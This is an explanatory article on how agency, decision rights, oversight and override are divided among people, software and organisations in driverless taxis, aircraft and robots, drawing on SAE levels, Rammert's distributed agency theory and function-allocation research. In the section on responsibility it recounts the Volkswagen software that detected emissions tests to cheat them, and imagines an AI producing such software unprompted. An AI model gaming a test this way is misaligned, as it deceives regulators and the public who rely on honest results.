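# Dividing agency and control between people and machines in cooperating robots and autonomous vehicles

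## What does it mean to divide agency and control between people and machines?

Robots, automated vehicles and other mobile machines rarely act on their own. A program may steer a car while the passenger chooses the destination, an employee in another building helps when roadworks block the way, and a company deals with the police. Dividing agency and control means deciding which person, organisation or machine does each of these tasks. The problem arises in driverless taxis, teams of robots, airliners, drones, ships and camera networks.

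Agency is the capacity to act and to make a difference. It comes in degrees and need not involve consciousness, so a program that brakes for a cyclist has some agency. In *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, Schrape (2025) distinguishes five levels of agency between people and technology, drawing partly on Werner Rammert, the sociologist who developed the theory of distributed agency.

### One ride in a driverless taxi

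Driverless taxis, which many people were using by 2026, show the division clearly. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, announced in March 2026 that it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week, twice as many as in April 2025, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Waymo also says its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026.

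Suppose a passenger in the San Francisco Bay Area orders a self-driving Waymo car. She chooses where to go and when to leave, but she has less control over the route. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes a "freeway" preference in Waymo's app. She can switch it on, and the app then determines whether her trip will use a freeway.

In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Waymo settled that question for her. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to keep its driverless cars off freeways. The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere else too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to the company's count in Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway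 operations of its self-driving cars*. The choice between freeway and city street has thus depended on a passenger, a program, a company and a state agency.

Once the car sets off, software steers, brakes, watches the traffic, signals and decides when to change lanes. Engineers call this moment-to-moment work the driving task. The usual definition comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. The driving task includes everything a driver does in traffic but excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel.

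The people who make an autonomous vehicle's map help determine how it behaves on the road. For *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles*, Tennant and Stilgoe (2021) interviewed about 50 developers, researchers and others between 2019 and 2021. They found that most developers use maps that record, to the centimetre, which fixed objects a car should expect. A former employee of one company said that a car could stop when a windstorm had knocked a traffic light askew, because the street no longer matched the map. Cars may well have become more tolerant since then, but in such a case someone who approved a map months earlier has helped determine where a taxi stops. Companies normally keep their maps to themselves, so the same firm may make the map and operate the taxi, though different people would do each job.

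Further on, the taxi meets unannounced roadworks, and its software can't find a way through. It sends a request to a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who marks out a path around the site. The car then drives that path itself. SAE International gives almost exactly this example.

The fleet operator behind the assistant puts each car into service, authorises trips, arranges repairs and decides which districts to serve. In late October 2026, for example, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five cities. Regulators limit what the operator can do. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger area and a new vehicle, the Ojai, but the California Public Utilities Commission also had to approve the passenger safety plan that went with them. Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reported in July that Waymo could not charge Californians for rides in the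 Ojai until the commission approved the plan. The commission did so on 14 August, in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

### Task, decision right, oversight, override and answerability

People ordinarily call most of this "control". SAE International strongly discourages that usage because the word means different things in engineering, law and conversation, and because saying that the driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest that no human authority is left. It helps to separate the word into five meanings.

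- Doing the task is carrying out the work itself, such as turning the wheel.
- A decision right is the recognised authority to settle a given choice, such as which street to take.
- Oversight is watching how the work is going.
- Override is the power to stop or change the work while it is under way.
- Answerability is the duty to account for the result.

In the taxi, these belong to different parties. The software drives, while the passenger has the right to choose the destination but cannot steer. She may have a limited power of override. SAE International describes vehicles without driver controls in which a passenger can pull an emergency stop lever. The software then determines where the car stops, either in a safer spot, such as the shoulder, or in its path. Answerability may lie with people who have never seen the street in question, since the functions that SAE International lists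 for fleet operations include acting as the responsible agent towards police, emergency services and other authorities.

Oversight and override are the easiest pair to confuse. Someone who watches a vehicle on a screen but cannot intervene has only oversight. A passenger who has been reading a novel can still pull the lever, so she has override without oversight. SAE International marks the difference by using "monitor" for watching and "supervise" for watching and responding as needed.

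Having a role is also different from performing it. Under SAE International's definitions, a driver who stops looking at the road while cruise control holds the speed is still the driver, with all of the driver's duties. The system's design and the instructions to the user determine the role. Experiments are needed to find out whether an ordinary person can perform it for an hour on an empty motorway.

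### Autonomy, supervision and help from a distance

Most people call such a taxi autonomous, meaning that it can act without outside direction or help. Robotics researchers long used the term for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but popular usage later extended it to almost anything automatic. SAE International no longer uses the term. Its committee objects that the word obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside parties for important functions, and that autonomy in law means self-government, whereas driving software runs on algorithms and obeys its users' commands.

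Tennant and Stilgoe find three promises mixed together in the word "autonomous": the traveller will be free from the burden of driving, the vehicle will need no human driver, and the technology will develop without interference from regulators or public worries. These promises can conflict, since a motorist who no longer drives may come to depend on a technology company to get anywhere. A vehicle with nobody aboard can also still depend on many people. Tennant and Stilgoe cite a count of 168 people needed to keep one "unmanned" Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. A reader therefore learns little from the claim that a machine is autonomous unless it specifies whom the machine is independent of and for which choices.

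Supervisory control is an older and more exact term. It means that a machine handles moment-to-moment control while a person decides the goals, watches the machine, and can intervene or override it. Engineers developed the idea for machines far from their operators, such as vehicles on the Moon and robots under the sea.

Remote assistance gives the distant person less than that. SAE International defines it as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage. For example, a car might stop because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The software performs the whole driving task throughout. The definition covers help only when such a situation arises, so it does not require the assistant to watch the car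 between requests.

In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time, and has the authority to overrule the software. The person need not be far away. Under SAE International's definition, a man who stands beside his car and holds down a button on the key fob while it parks is a remote driver, because he watches for obstacles and releases the button if a dog runs into the way. He would also be a remote driver if he sat in the back seat. A police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that cars should ignore a stop sign is not a remote driver, because the officer only changes the conditions to which the software responds.

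### The six driving levels

SAE International is best known for its scale of six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. The levels depend on who steers and controls speed, who watches the road and responds to it, and who is the fallback. The April 2021 edition is still current, although work on a successor to the version that SAE International shares with the standards body ISO began in August 2023, according to DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

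The fallback is whoever must act when something fails or when the vehicle is about to leave the conditions the system was designed for. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, which can include particular roads, districts, weather or hours of the day. The fallback often brings the vehicle to a stable stop, preferably out of traffic, which SAE International calls a minimal risk condition.

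| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person ready to take over | Limited |
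| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled driver could reasonably drive |

At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps the distance to the car in front while the driver steers. At Level 2 the system handles both, but the driver still has to watch the road constantly. At Level 3 the system also watches the road, so the person may do other things. The person doesn't have to watch for a request to take over, but has to respond when the system issues one. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request.

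At Level 4 nobody has to respond. A passenger may be asleep when a part fails, and the car will switch on its hazard lights and pull onto the shoulder by itself. A driverless taxi that keeps to a fixed service area is Level 4. Level 5 removes the restriction to particular places and conditions.

People may also have less immediate power to override the machine as it performs more of the task. Up to Level 3, the system hands over control as soon as the user asks, but at Levels 4 and 5 it may wait, for example until the car has come out of a tight bend.

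An automation level is weak evidence of how well a vehicle drives, because it reflects what the manufacturer intends. SAE International concedes that no complete test could establish a feature's level, and a prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 while a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene. Levels also apply to individual features, so the level in use can change during a trip. The same car may offer Level 2 on the highway and Level 4 in a car park.

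The levels are also categories with no ranking implied, but Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that people still treat them as a ranking. They cite a survey from before any Level 3 car was on sale in Europe, in which 92 per cent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. Specialists can make mistakes with the levels too. Kim and colleagues give lane keeping assistance as an example of Level 1, but SAE International leaves it off the scale because it intervenes only for a moment. The feature they describe holds the car in the middle of its lane, which is closer to what SAE International calls lane centering.

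Their more serious complaint is that the scale barely accounts for collaboration. In shared control, person and machine act on the same control at the same time, as when a steering wheel pushes gently against the driver's hands. The scale cannot record how much each contributes. It also leaves out who picks the destination and who is responsible for the trip, because SAE International meant it as a technical description of the driving task. Two taxi services could both run at Level 4 but divide everything outside the driving task differently.

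### When machines cooperate

A system is cooperative when its units exchange information and adjust to one another. SAE International calls a driving system cooperative if it relies on communication or cooperation with outside parties for important functions. By that definition, a driverless taxi that needs a remote assistant to get past roadworks is cooperative, at least while the assistant is helping.

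The units can also all be machines. Two robots carrying a long panel share their positions, and each slows down when the other does. The collision-avoidance systems of two airliners exchange signals so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. Uncrewed survey boats can divide a stretch of sea among themselves and redivide it when one breaks down. In a surveillance network, a camera about to lose sight of a moving person can send the person's position to the next camera, which turns to continue tracking them.

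The standard road example is a convoy of cars travelling fast with very small gaps between them. If someone in the third car asks to take the wheel, SAE International allows the software to delay the handover until it has steered the car safely out of the line, because a human driver may not be able to keep such small gaps. How soon that person can take over therefore depends on the cars in front and behind.

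## Who is acting when people, machines and programs act together?

In *Where the action is*, Rammert (2008) uses a holiday flight to ask who is acting when no single person or program accounts for what happens. The same question arises with a convoy of automated cars.

### Who flies the tourists to Tenerife?

Rammert lists the people, machines and programs that might be flying an Airbus when it takes 200 tourists to Tenerife. The people include the pilot, co-pilot, radio operator and air traffic controller, and behind them the tourist office, the airline and the aviation industry. The machines include the jet engines, rudder, radio, radar and a booking machine. The programs include the autopilot, navigation system and reservation software.

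On a flight, there are four possible actors among the people alone. The pilot is the most obvious, because he knows where the plane is going, can intervene, and answers for the flight as the person in command. But the crew as a team, or the crew and ground controllers as a scattered group that divides the work, seem a better answer, because past accidents show that an exchange between pilot and co-pilot, or between pilot and controller, can determine whether two planes collide. The fourth is the airline, a company that planned the route and departure time and whose plan the pilot carries out.

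Engineers would probably start with the machines, because the flight depends on the engines. Rammert accepts that engines and rudders contribute, but he thinks calling them agents adds little to the explanation. The term fits programs better, because the autopilot measures and corrects height, speed and direction for most of the flight, and the automatic landing system sometimes even limits the pilot's ability to intervene.

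Rammert answers that a hybrid constellation, a mixed ensemble of people, machines and programs acting together, flies the tourists. To understand the flight, a researcher has to find out how the ensemble divides and connects its activities, and how much agency each part has in a given situation. Rammert recommends this approach only for advanced technology in established ensembles of this kind.

People still name the pilot because they pick one act out of a long series of activities and credit it to one author. Rammert compares this with Descartes, who alone is credited with "I think, therefore I am". Descartes was reading and answering other thinkers, and printers and philosophy professors later spread the sentence. Crediting a single author makes teaching easier, but it is a poor way to find out who did what.

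In 2002, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer already asked in *Technik und Handeln* who flies the tourists to Tenerife. They considered "the airline" as correct an answer as "the pilot". "The plane" can also be the subject of the sentence, but taken alone it makes only grammatical sense, since no plane would take tourists anywhere by itself.

### A brake that gains functions

If an autopilot contributes more than a rudder, a scale helps describe how much more. Rammert proposes one with five levels for technical objects and illustrates it with a brake to which engineers add functions one at a time.

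| Level | What the object does | Other examples | The brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Moves only when something outside moves it | Hammer | A simple mechanical tool |
| Semi-active | Does one part of the work itself | Record player | A small motor works the brake |
| Reactive | Adjusts through a feedback loop | Adaptive heating | A measuring instrument feeds readings back to the brake |
| Proactive | Starts programs by itself | Stability control in a car | The brake on a high-speed train monitors conditions, computes and begins to act |
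| Cooperative | Coordinates itself with other units | Mobile robots | The brakes at different wheels communicate |

The same object can therefore be at any level, depending on its equipment and connections. Rammert sees no benefit in talking about agency at the first two levels, and perhaps none at the third. For example, when a motor presses a brake against a wheel, a mechanical description is complete.

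The concept of agency becomes useful for explaining a system when its parts can behave in more than one way and change their behaviour through contact with each other or their surroundings. Rammert adds that some of the parts should search for new information and use it to choose what to do. A mechanic can explain an old brake by following the cable, but to explain why a cooperative brake pressed harder on one wheel than on another, she also has to know what information the units exchanged.

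Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer give the example of a driver braking on an icy road. When she presses the pedal, a computer compares the speed, the weight of the car and the friction at all four wheels within hundredths of a second, then issues a command different from hers that should prevent a skid. The driver, the program and the road surface all affect how the car slows down.

### Causality, contingency and intentionality

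The five levels apply only to technical objects, so they cannot be used to compare a pilot with an autopilot. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer developed a second scale for such comparisons. It has three levels, and each adds a condition to the one below.

- Causality means that the behaviour makes a difference to what happens.
- Contingency means that the person or machine could also have behaved differently.
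- Intentionality means that someone or something uses a vocabulary of beliefs, goals and intentions to steer or interpret the behaviour.

A bank clerk and a cash machine both count out money, and at the level of causality it doesn't matter which of them does it. If the customer changes her mind and asks for a smaller sum in small notes, the clerk can adjust, but the cash machine that Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer had in mind would continue with its program. A more flexible machine would also have some of this ability to adjust, or contingency.

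Each level also has degrees. A cause may produce a brief disturbance or a lasting change. A program may choose from a short, fixed list of options or generate new ones. At the third level, an onlooker may credit a machine with a simple disposition, or a complex vocabulary of intentions may guide what the machine does.

The third level is the most contentious. Some programmers write software agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Such an agent keeps a goal until it is reached or proves unattainable, and keeps a commitment until it is met or the other party releases the agent from it. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer argue that the word "goal" here refers to something that determines how the program runs, but they do not conclude that the agent is conscious. It is rather pointless to say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too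 cold, because the mechanical description is simpler.

People do not always act at the highest level either. Rammert suggests that only five per cent of human activities would show reflected intentions if they were counted, but he reports no such count, so the figure is best read as a guess. The general point is still plausible, because a pilot running through a familiar checklist may be acting more routinely than the plane's software.

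The three levels come from the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, who identified three features of action. An actor makes a difference, could have acted otherwise at any stage, and can usually explain the action if asked. Giddens treated these as aspects of a single concept. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer turn them into separate levels, which they acknowledge goes against his intention. They argue that Giddens has difficulty with the question of whether every action has to be intentional, and that this difficulty is resolved if not all three features matter in every situation.

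Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer also change the third feature. Giddens looked for an actor who can give an explanation, but they look for the use of intentional language, which may come from an engineer or an onlooker. This change allows software to reach the top level. Anyone who believes that action depends on being able to give one's own reasons will probably reject it.

### Interaction, intra-activity and interactivity

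Both scales grade one participant at a time, but a flight also depends on how the participants relate to each other. Rammert names these relations according to who or what takes part. Interaction is between people, for example when a controller tells a pilot to change height. Intra-activity is between technical agents, such as an autopilot and a navigation system. Interactivity is between people and objects, such as the pilot and the autopilot.

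These relations can affect each other. In the convoy, for example, a passenger may ask her own car for a handover (interactivity), and the exchanges between the cars (intra-activity) can delay it. Rammert therefore thinks that when a technical system's parts are active and loosely connected, researchers need to look inside it to understand what its users experience.

Rammert takes his method from pragmatism, which holds that the meaning of an act depends on what follows it. If someone's eye twitches, a second person winks back and the first one laughs, they are flirting. If both look away in embarrassment, they have treated the twitch as a nervous tic. Rammert applies the same reasoning to people and machines. A flashing sign on a screen might be a fault, a routine prompt or the work of spy software, and an observer has to follow the exchange to find out which.

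The relation between people and machines has also changed as machines have gained functions. People use a hammer as an instrument, but they have to instruct a programmable machine. More recent programs can respond with questions, such as whether the user really wants to delete a document, and can adapt to the person using them. Rammert concludes that such a user is neither the machine's master nor its slave, so who is steering whom has to be decided case by case.

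### Hierarchy and framed interactivity

Rammert distinguishes two ways of fitting together the parts of a constellation, hierarchy and framed interactivity. In a hierarchy, designers divide the work into specialised tasks, fix their order in advance and connect them tightly under general rules. A ship's chain of command is an example.

In framed interactivity, the units work in parallel, have looser connections and adapt to each other within set limits. Survey boats that divide a stretch of sea among themselves work in roughly this way, as do football-playing robots that pass to one another. Rammert saw this arrangement as a possible model for future design, though in 2008 he still described it as rare. He would like sociologists and computer scientists to build such agents together.

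Rammert (2002) makes his main case for distributed systems in *Technik als verteilte Aktion*, arguing that systems whose units adjust to each other are more flexible and robust than rigid hierarchies. He expects this advantage when a system has very many parts and its surroundings change quickly. The 2008 paper adds that hierarchy works best with fixed inputs, routine work and a stable environment, as in mass production.

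A fixed sequence stops when one step fails, unless its designers foresaw the failure. Units that can exchange roles may find another way to finish the work. But this flexibility also makes the result harder to predict, and a passenger or safety inspector may care more about predictability.

Rammert takes practical evidence from Edwin Hutchins, a psychologist and ethnographer who studied navigation at sea. Hutchins observed a warship's crew who had to bring the long vessel through the narrow entrance of San Diego harbour after its navigation system had broken down. In such navigation, one person looks for landmarks, another measures angles and a third draws lines on the chart, while others count, pass on and correct the figures. Hutchins called this distributed cognition, because several people and their instruments work out the ship's position together. He also studied Polynesian sailors,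 who crossed the Pacific without sophisticated instruments.

In Rammert's account of the study, the participants overlapped, experimented and gradually settled into a common way of working, without anyone having to plan how the activities would fit together. He takes this as proof that distributed work needs no planning, specialisation or hierarchy.

The San Diego case supports the claim about flexibility, since the team brought the ship in without its usual equipment. It is weaker evidence against hierarchy, because the team improvised within a warship's existing order of ranks and trained specialists. No one could compare the team's performance with how it would have done under a fixed plan. Rammert offers no such comparison for machines either, so his claim about robustness remains a hypothesis. An experimenter could test it by giving the same task to two groups of robots, one with a fixed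 chain of command and one without, and then disabling some robots in each.

Rammert hopes for frames that are "balanced and consented", but he doesn't explain whose consent counts in setting the limits or who may change a limit when a unit reaches it. Whoever sets the limits for a group of robots may have more control than anyone who gives orders during the work.

In the 2002 paper, Rammert suggests that safety might even improve, because people would be more aware that no system is perfect, whereas adding rigid systems can make unforeseen breakdowns more likely. But he sets aside the consequences for safety, risk, ethics and responsibility as a separate topic.

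### Should things count as actors?

Bruno Latour, the leading proponent of actor-network theory, goes further than Rammert and counts anything that makes a difference to what others do as an actor. A speed bump makes motorists slow down, and a heavy fob on a hotel key encourages guests to return the key. To find out what a thing does, Latour imagines what people would have to do without it. Without the speed bump, someone might have to stand in the road and stop the cars.

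Rammert agrees that researchers should not assume in advance that only people can act, but he has two objections to Latour's approach. Latour counts anything that can be the subject of a sentence as an actor, which hides the differences in what things do. He also describes who is connected to whom, but pays little attention to the exchanges that form and change these connections. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer add that Latour's vocabulary cannot be used to distinguish a speed bump from even the simplest software that reacts to its surroundings.

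This objection is fair for anyone who wants to know how control is divided. A speed bump and an automatic brake both slow a car, but the brake might also have stayed off, and an accident investigator would want to know why it did or did not engage. Latour's approach is still a useful warning against assuming that a more sophisticated device matters more, since a speed bump may prevent more accidents on a street than the most advanced brake.

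Harry Collins and Martin Kusch defend nearly the opposite position. In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), as Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer summarise it, they separate behaviour, which is observable movement, from action, which is intended behaviour. They argue that machines can only behave, and so can imitate only "mimeomorphic" actions, which people already perform the same way each time. Machines cannot imitate "polymorphic" actions, which vary with the meaning of the situation.

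Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer reply that the premise contains this conclusion. If machines are defined as only able to behave, no observation could show a machine acting. They also find the choice between fixed routine and full understanding too rigid, because it leaves out programs that learn from earlier exchanges or adjust to a situation.

The reply is convincing about the definition. But Collins and Kusch also set a limit on what machines can imitate, and that limit now looks much too low. A driverless taxi handles city streets where hardly any two situations are the same. Their distinction between acting and behaving can still hold, because it concerns intention rather than performance.

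Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, also reserve intention for people, but they aim to find out who is responsible. An alarm clock that rings has causal agency because it produces an effect, while a person who tells a friend it is time to leave has intentional agency. When people act with technology, users, designers and artefacts share what Johnson and Verdicchio call triadic agency. Users want to achieve something, designers create an artefact for that purpose, and the artefact has effects that people could not produce alone.

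Johnson and Verdicchio's main example is the Volkswagen emissions fraud. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls on during the test and off during ordinary driving, when emissions could reach 40 times the legal limit. They treat top management as the users, the engineers as the designers and the software as the artefact, and the fraud required all three.

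Managers said the engineers had decided on the software themselves. But Johnson and Verdicchio point out that management had set the goals of meeting the emissions standard and reaching a certain level of performance, and had created a culture in which engineers were afraid to report failure. Responsibility therefore depends on people's intentions as well as on who wrote the code.

Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that an advanced AI replaces the engineers and develops the same software without any instruction to cheat. The AI would take the designers' place in the triad, but they write that blaming it would "make no sense and do no good". The philosopher Sven Nyholm similarly describes robots as partners that work under human supervision.

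Rammert (2003) would probably agree about blame, since he accepts in *Technik in Aktion* that an autopilot has no legal responsibility for an aircraft's course and calls the point banal. He wants to know what changes in a flight when software does more of the flying. Causal agency does little to answer that question because it applies equally to an alarm clock and an autopilot. The concept of a hybrid constellation captures the difference, but it does not identify who should answer for the result.

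The triad leaves out the motorists who bought and drove the Volkswagens, because Johnson and Verdicchio use "users" to mean whoever commissions an artefact. For a driverless taxi, it would also leave out the passenger, the remote assistant and the state agency that decides where the car may go.

### Does the scale predict anything?

Rammert himself offers his five levels for description and classification. They do seem to be a matter of convenience, because his earlier 2003 paper uses a different scale. Its levels are passive, active, reactive, interactive and transactive, and he illustrates the scale with a drill. A hand drill is passive and a power drill is active. A reactive drill would switch to hammer action when it met harder concrete, and an interactive one would find its own way through rock within a programmed corridor.

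In that version, groups of software agents that coordinate with each other are on the fourth level. The fifth requires a system to reflect on its own goals and change them, and Rammert thought that only human teams had reached it so far. In the 2008 version, self-coordinating systems are at the top. Neither paper reports an observation that made the change necessary, so the levels are not fixed in the way that points on a temperature scale are.

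Rammert expects people to stop treating machines as mere instruments as the machines gain more options. That would imply that people seldom treat simple machines socially, but experiments by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, which Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer describe, suggest otherwise. Two computers behaved identically, but participants found one more helpful when a symbol marked it as part of their team. People also criticised a computer more gently when they gave their verdict to that computer rather than another.

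*Deutung und Delegation* (Schulz-Schaeffer 2008) mentions a more extreme case, in which an American shot his laptop in anger. People's reactions are therefore a poor measure of what a machine can do. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer respond that all agency, including that of humans, ultimately rests on attribution, and that societies change their rules for attributing it. The law, for example, came to treat associations and companies as persons. This argument makes their account more consistent but harder to test, because a machine's level of agency can then depend partly on what people have agreed to call it.

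In their one forecast, from 2002, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer wrote that driverless cars were only experiments and that the future of car autopilots lay in adapting them to the person at the wheel. The growth of Waymo's driverless taxi service is strong evidence against this forecast, but not against the scale, because the forecast did not follow from it. A car with a human driver and a taxi with a remote assistant are both hybrid constellations, and the theory fits them equally well, so nobody could have used it in 2002 to predict which of the two would succeed.

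The theory is more useful as a source of questions. After an air accident, investigators and courts look at the flight recorder, the software, the engines, maintenance and air traffic control. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer observe that this approach divides responsibility much more finely than the usual choice between human error and technical failure. Among the questions they raise, an investigator can check whether the pilot could still break off an automated sequence and steer differently, and whether the program could correct a pilot's mistake without being asked.

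According to its published description, Rammert's 2025 book, *Distributed Agency & Digital Technology*, extends the theory to more cases, including air traffic control, autonomous driving, video surveillance and systems of many software agents. It presents a "post-ANT" programme, one that moves beyond actor-network theory, and examines how autonomy and control are "distributed and attributed". The book also updates his theory of technology, including his idea of technization, which in the 2002 chapter meant fixing a chain of events so that people can expect and calculate its effects, whether the chain runs through a trained routine, a machine or a program.

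Case studies like these could provide the comparisons that a thought experiment about a flight cannot. They would have to show, for example, that one constellation copes better with the same disturbance than another with a different distribution of agency.

Even a scale of agency that passed such a test would not measure authority. A passenger can end a taxi ride with an emergency stop lever, though the lever has far less agency than the taxi's software. An account of who controls such a system therefore has to record who has the right to make which decisions, separately from levels of agency.

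## In what ways can decisions be divided between a person and a machine?

Function allocation means assigning each function of a system to a person or a machine. Engineers began to study it systematically in 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control. Fitts assigned each function wholly to one or the other. Later methods split a single decision into steps, move control back and forth between the person and the machine, or combine the commands of both.

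### Fitts's list

Fitts and nine co-authors compared people with the machines of their day in 11 statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

| People did better | Machines did better |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
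| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

An engineer who applies the list literally breaks a job into functions and gives each one to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. In air traffic control, a computer would calculate when two flight paths will cross, and a controller would judge which aircraft should turn. The method is quick and easy to understand. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review that found the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique.

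Several entries on the list are now out of date. Computers store far more than anyone can remember, and the software in a driverless taxi recognises cyclists and traffic lights. Fitts and his co-authors warned that they could not foresee what machines people would build. De Winter and Dodou defend the rule behind the list, that people automate a function when a machine performs it better. They treat the rule as a scientific theory that explains decisions engineers have already made, and they accept that it leaves out job satisfaction, fatigue and the organisation in which people work. The rule may well explain why automation spreads, but it gives an engineer little help with a task that people and machines can both do well, such as spotting a pedestrian in daylight, or with one that neither can do well.

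The main objection is that the list treats people and machines as interchangeable parts. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that automation changes people's remaining work. (MABA-MABA, a nickname for such lists, stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) If software takes over a train's braking, for example, the driver has to know when the software might brake too late and keep up a skill she seldom uses. Neither task existed before, so nobody could have allocated it by comparing how well people and machines brake. Dekker and Woods would ask how to make people and machines "get along together" rather than who does what.

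*The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that Fitts's approach measured people against machines from the start. The approach used training, design and automation as remedies, partly to make people as reliable as the equipment.

### Ten levels of automation

In a 1978 report on controlling undersea robots remotely, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described a scale of arrangements between fully manual and fully automatic work. The version engineers usually quote has ten levels.

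| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if she asks |
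| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the program determines that it should |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for decision rights because it changes the default, even though the operator's screen and two buttons stay the same. At level 5, the machine waits for the operator's approval, while at level 6 it acts unless she objects. If she doesn't respond because she is on the phone, she has in effect agreed.

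The scale gives designers a compact way to compare systems, and regulators adopted the idea. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US aviation regulator's design standard, lists levels of automation from high to low. SAE International's six driving levels are a later, broadly similar scale.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale mostly concerns choosing an option and carrying it out. Two systems could both be at level 5 even if one operator sees the scene for herself and the other sees only a summary prepared by software. The second operator's approval is a weaker safeguard because she has no independent way to notice a mistake.

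### Rating four stages separately

Sheridan later helped refine the scale. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide a task into the stages of gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, each of which can have its own level of automation. A weather radar, for example, gathers information automatically but leaves the pilot to decide whether to fly.

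A delivery robot might have to cross a road seven metres wide with no traffic lights. A remote operator can see through its cameras.

At the first stage, the robot's cameras and radar gather information. This stage is highly automated because the operator receives only what the sensors record. She might be able to turn a camera towards a parked van, but she can't walk around it to see what is coming.

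Software then analyses the data. The robot moves at 1.4 metres a second, so it needs five seconds to cross. A car 60 metres away at 50 kilometres an hour will arrive in 4.3 seconds, which is too soon. Once that car has passed, the next one is 140 metres away and will take about ten seconds to arrive. The software marks this gap as safe, with five seconds to spare.

The designer might put the decision stage at level 5, where the robot displays its recommendation to cross and the operator has to approve it. After she presses the button, the software drives the robot to the other side. Three stages are therefore highly automated, but a person still has the right to decide.

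The operator's approval takes time, which makes this arrangement less cautious than it looks. If she needs three seconds to look at the screen and press the button, the margin shrinks from five seconds to two. The designer could have the software recommend only longer gaps, but then the robot would wait longer on a busy road. The designer could also let the robot start by itself and give the operator a stop button, which moves the decision to the machine and leaves the person with an override.

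Parasuraman and colleagues recommend judging a design first by its effects on people, including their workload, awareness of what is happening, complacency and loss of skill. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. A level of automation acceptable for crossing a quiet lane might be unacceptable for crossing a dual carriageway.

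Later research gives some support to separating the stages. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of US scientific advisers, concludes that automation is most useful when it helps people understand events. Automating a whole function, from gathering data to acting, leaves them the least aware of what is happening. But rating the four stages separately does not show how they affect each other. In the road example, the software's analysis goes out of date because the person is slow to decide.

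### Traded control and adjustable autonomy

A rating describes a system at one moment, but the division of work may need to change. Endsley, an engineer who specialises in people's awareness of automated systems, asks in the slides *Situation awareness and the future of automation* which function to automate, how much and when.

In traded control, the person and the machine take turns. The delivery robot might drive itself along the pavement until it reaches roadworks, when the operator takes full control, steers it through, and later gives control back. It should always be clear who is steering, which makes traded control easier to explain than arrangements in which both steer at once. The difficult part is the handover, because the operator may need time to understand a situation she has not been watching.

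Adjustable autonomy adds rules for when control should pass between person and machine. Each rule needs a trigger, such as approaching roadworks, and a person or machine with the authority to start the change. It also needs a default action in case the other party does not respond. A robot that asks for help and gets no answer could wait on the pavement, but waiting in the middle of a road would be dangerous.

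Using a single threshold to switch control can cause trouble. Suppose the software hands control to the person whenever its confidence in its position falls below 70 per cent and resumes when confidence rises above that level. If confidence hovers around 70 per cent, control will pass back and forth every few seconds. Engineers can prevent this by using two thresholds, perhaps handing over at 60 per cent and resuming only at 80.

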